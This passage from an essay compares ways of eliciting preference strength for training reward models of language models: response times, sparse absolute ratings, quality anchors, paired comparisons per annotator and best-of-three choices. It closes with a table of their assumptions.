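| United | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Divided | 0.20 | 0.12 |

In the divided population, most votes for z come from people who strongly prefer it and therefore decide faster. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each vote so that the weighted average equals the population's average utility difference, apart from sampling error. For fast answers the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, where t is the decision time, so halving t slightly more than doubles the weight. The method works even if people are anonymous and each answers only once.

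The method requires everyone to share the same boundary, which it can estimate from the fastest responses. In simulations and on real choices between amounts of money paid at different dates, it did as well as a version that was given the boundary, while a method using only choices remained biased even with more data. Standard datasets for aligning language models do not record response times, so testing the method on annotators who compare long texts would require new data. Reading time could easily hide differences in decision time, and someone who skims a long proof may answer quickly without having a strong preference.

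Response times do not determine a common scale across prompts either. If we multiply the drift, the random movement and the boundary on one prompt by the same number, the walk still reaches the boundary at the same moment, so choices and response times stay the same while the implied utility difference changes. The same argument applies to differences between people.

ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues proposed, relies less on the exact form of the relationship. It groups comparisons made under similar conditions, such as those by one annotator, and ranks them from fastest to slowest. Training then favors larger utility differences for the faster choices. If s₁ and s₂ are the learned differences for a fast and a slow choice, the model assigns the observed order a probability of

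$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator represents a difference of zero, which encourages the model to score the preferred response higher. Differences of 2 and 1, in that order, give a probability of 49%, compared with 22% for 1 and 2. When a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

In tests with simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of it. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, so the advantage came from the times. For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators as the signal instead of response times.

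If medical and style comparisons share a group, the medical preferences may look weak because people read the medical answers slowly. Separating them avoids this error, but then the ranking no longer shows which kind of preference is stronger, which matters for tradeoffs between prompts.

### A few absolute ratings

A developer could collect rankings as usual and add a small number of ratings. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) proves that when voters rank m options, the number of ratings each voter must give to keep the worst-case loss, or distortion, within a constant factor grows no faster than log² m.

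A simplified version shows why so few ratings can be enough. Suppose a voter has ranked 1,000 options and values the best at 100. Because the options are in order, about ten ratings locate the last one worth at least 50. Another ten locate the last one worth at least 25, and so on. These cutoffs divide the options into bands, and giving every option in a band the value of the lowest one understates it by at most a factor of two. About ten bands are enough, because everything below them is worth less than a thousandth of the best option. The voter therefore provides roughly 100 ratings instead of 1,000. With only four options, this method would not reduce the number of ratings.

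*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture that about log m ratings per voter would be enough. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) cites a lower bound that grows almost as fast, so far fewer ratings would not be enough.

Zhao and colleagues apply the result to language models, again treating prompts as voters. Their statement of it omits "per voter", but the original theorem implies that every prompt needs its own ratings. They suggest that annotators could flag especially poor responses or say how strong some of their preferences are. They leave open how to calibrate these signals.

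The ratings must also use a scale that means the same thing for every voter. Amanatidis and colleagues allow answers to be wrong by up to a constant factor, at the cost of a weaker guarantee. They also consider the easier question of whether one option is at least d times as good as another. About log² m of these questions also suffice, but only if each voter's values add up to the same total. If the voters are prompts, this assumption would mean that a medical question could not matter more overall than a birthday greeting.

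Zhao and colleagues mention another simple remedy, having annotators declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the opening example with one medical and two everyday prompts, the style gains on the everyday prompts would become ties, so model A would win. This works only if annotators apply the same threshold to every prompt, and it discards small gains that could together be important.

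### Ratings against fixed anchors

In May 2026, Fang, Han and colleagues proposed asking whether each response exceeds two fixed levels of quality (*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*). They assume that the utility of a response follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, where s reflects disagreement. Comparisons alone don't determine the overall scale of r and s, just as they don't determine the scale when noise varies between prompts.

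Two anchors, τ₁ and τ₂, solve this. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the standard normal curve reaches the observed shares of judgments above each anchor. Then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

For example, the anchors could be at 0 and 1. If 84% of judgments place a response above the lower anchor and 50% place it above the higher one, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the share above the lower anchor is 69% instead of 84%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

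The anchors provide a common scale only if they represent the same utility on every prompt. The anchor "acceptable" may not, since an acceptable poem and an acceptable answer about drug doses can differ greatly in value.

Fang and colleagues report better results than the alternatives on four datasets with disagreeing annotators, both for the reward models and for the language models trained with them. But they obtained the anchor labels by dividing up scores from existing reward models or from judges such as language models. Their results show that these labels can help training, but not that people apply the anchors consistently. If the scores come from a reward model trained on comparisons within prompts, the anchors also depend on that model's arbitrary scale.

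### Asking each annotator for more

Two choices from the same person can reveal a pattern that single choices hide. In an invented example, half the people in one population want longer responses and half want shorter ones. In another population, half want formal responses and half want casual ones. We ask everyone to make two choices:

- a long, formal response or a short, casual one;
- a long, casual response or a short, formal one.

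Each choice splits both populations evenly, but half the people in the first population pick the long response both times, and nobody in the second does.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, two comparisons per person determine the full distribution of weights in the population. One comparison per person also determines it if people answer only when their preference is strong enough. One ordinary comparison per person determines only the average weights, which is sufficient to find the response with the highest average utility but not to measure inequality.

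This result is consistent with the earlier proofs that comparisons cannot determine average utility, because Ge and colleagues add strong assumptions. Each person's weights form a vector of length 1, which rules out some people caring more overall than others. Each person also applies the same weights to every prompt, and the available comparisons cover every possible mix of features. A person's choice between an accurate, clumsy response and an inaccurate, polished one would then show how much they value accuracy on every prompt. This also settles tradeoffs between prompts, but only if the features correctly capture how much more accuracy matters in a medical answer than in a limerick.

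*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that binary labels can mix up groups with different preferences and that annotators may need to judge three responses at a time instead of two.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can reveal correlations in their preferences that pairwise votes cannot. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that how much people value each response follows a joint normal distribution, in which people who like one response may also tend to like another. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, and every pair splits the vote evenly. If opinions of the three are unrelated and vary equally, each response is the best for a third of people. If people value A and B almost identically, C is the best for about half of them, and A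 and B for about a quarter each.

They prove that best-of-three choices determine the averages and correlations, apart from an overall shift and scale. The proof covers larger sets by linking groups of three that share two responses. If every group stays within one prompt, nothing links the scales of different prompts, so annotators would again have to compare responses across prompts. The result also relies heavily on the assumption that utilities are normally distributed. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten leaves that person's choice among three unchanged, so the choices alone cannot show who has more at stake.

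### How the alternatives compare

| Information | Strength within a prompt? | Common scale across prompts? | Comparable between people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries within one prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Lotteries across prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choices between improvements on different prompts | Yes, with enough choices | Yes, with enough choices | No |
| Choices between whole models | Yes, if the models vary enough | Yes, if the models vary enough | No |
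| Willingness to pay | Yes | Yes, if utility is linear in money | Only if a dollar matters equally to everyone |
| Graded labels | Roughly, up to the top grade | Only if grades mean the same on every prompt | Only if everyone uses the grades alike |
| Response times | Yes, if the decision model holds | Only if noise is the same on every prompt | Only if noise and boundaries are the same for everyone |
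| A few absolute ratings | Approximately | Only if ratings mean the same on every prompt | Only if everyone uses the scale alike |
| Two fixed anchors | Yes, if utilities are normally distributed | Only if anchors mean the same on every prompt | Only if everyone places the anchors alike |
| Two comparisons per annotator | Yes, if utility is a weighted sum of features | Only if the same weights apply to every prompt | By assumption, since everyone's weights have the same overall size |
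| Best-of-three choices | Yes, if utilities are jointly normal | Only if the choices mix prompts | By assumption, through the normal distribution |
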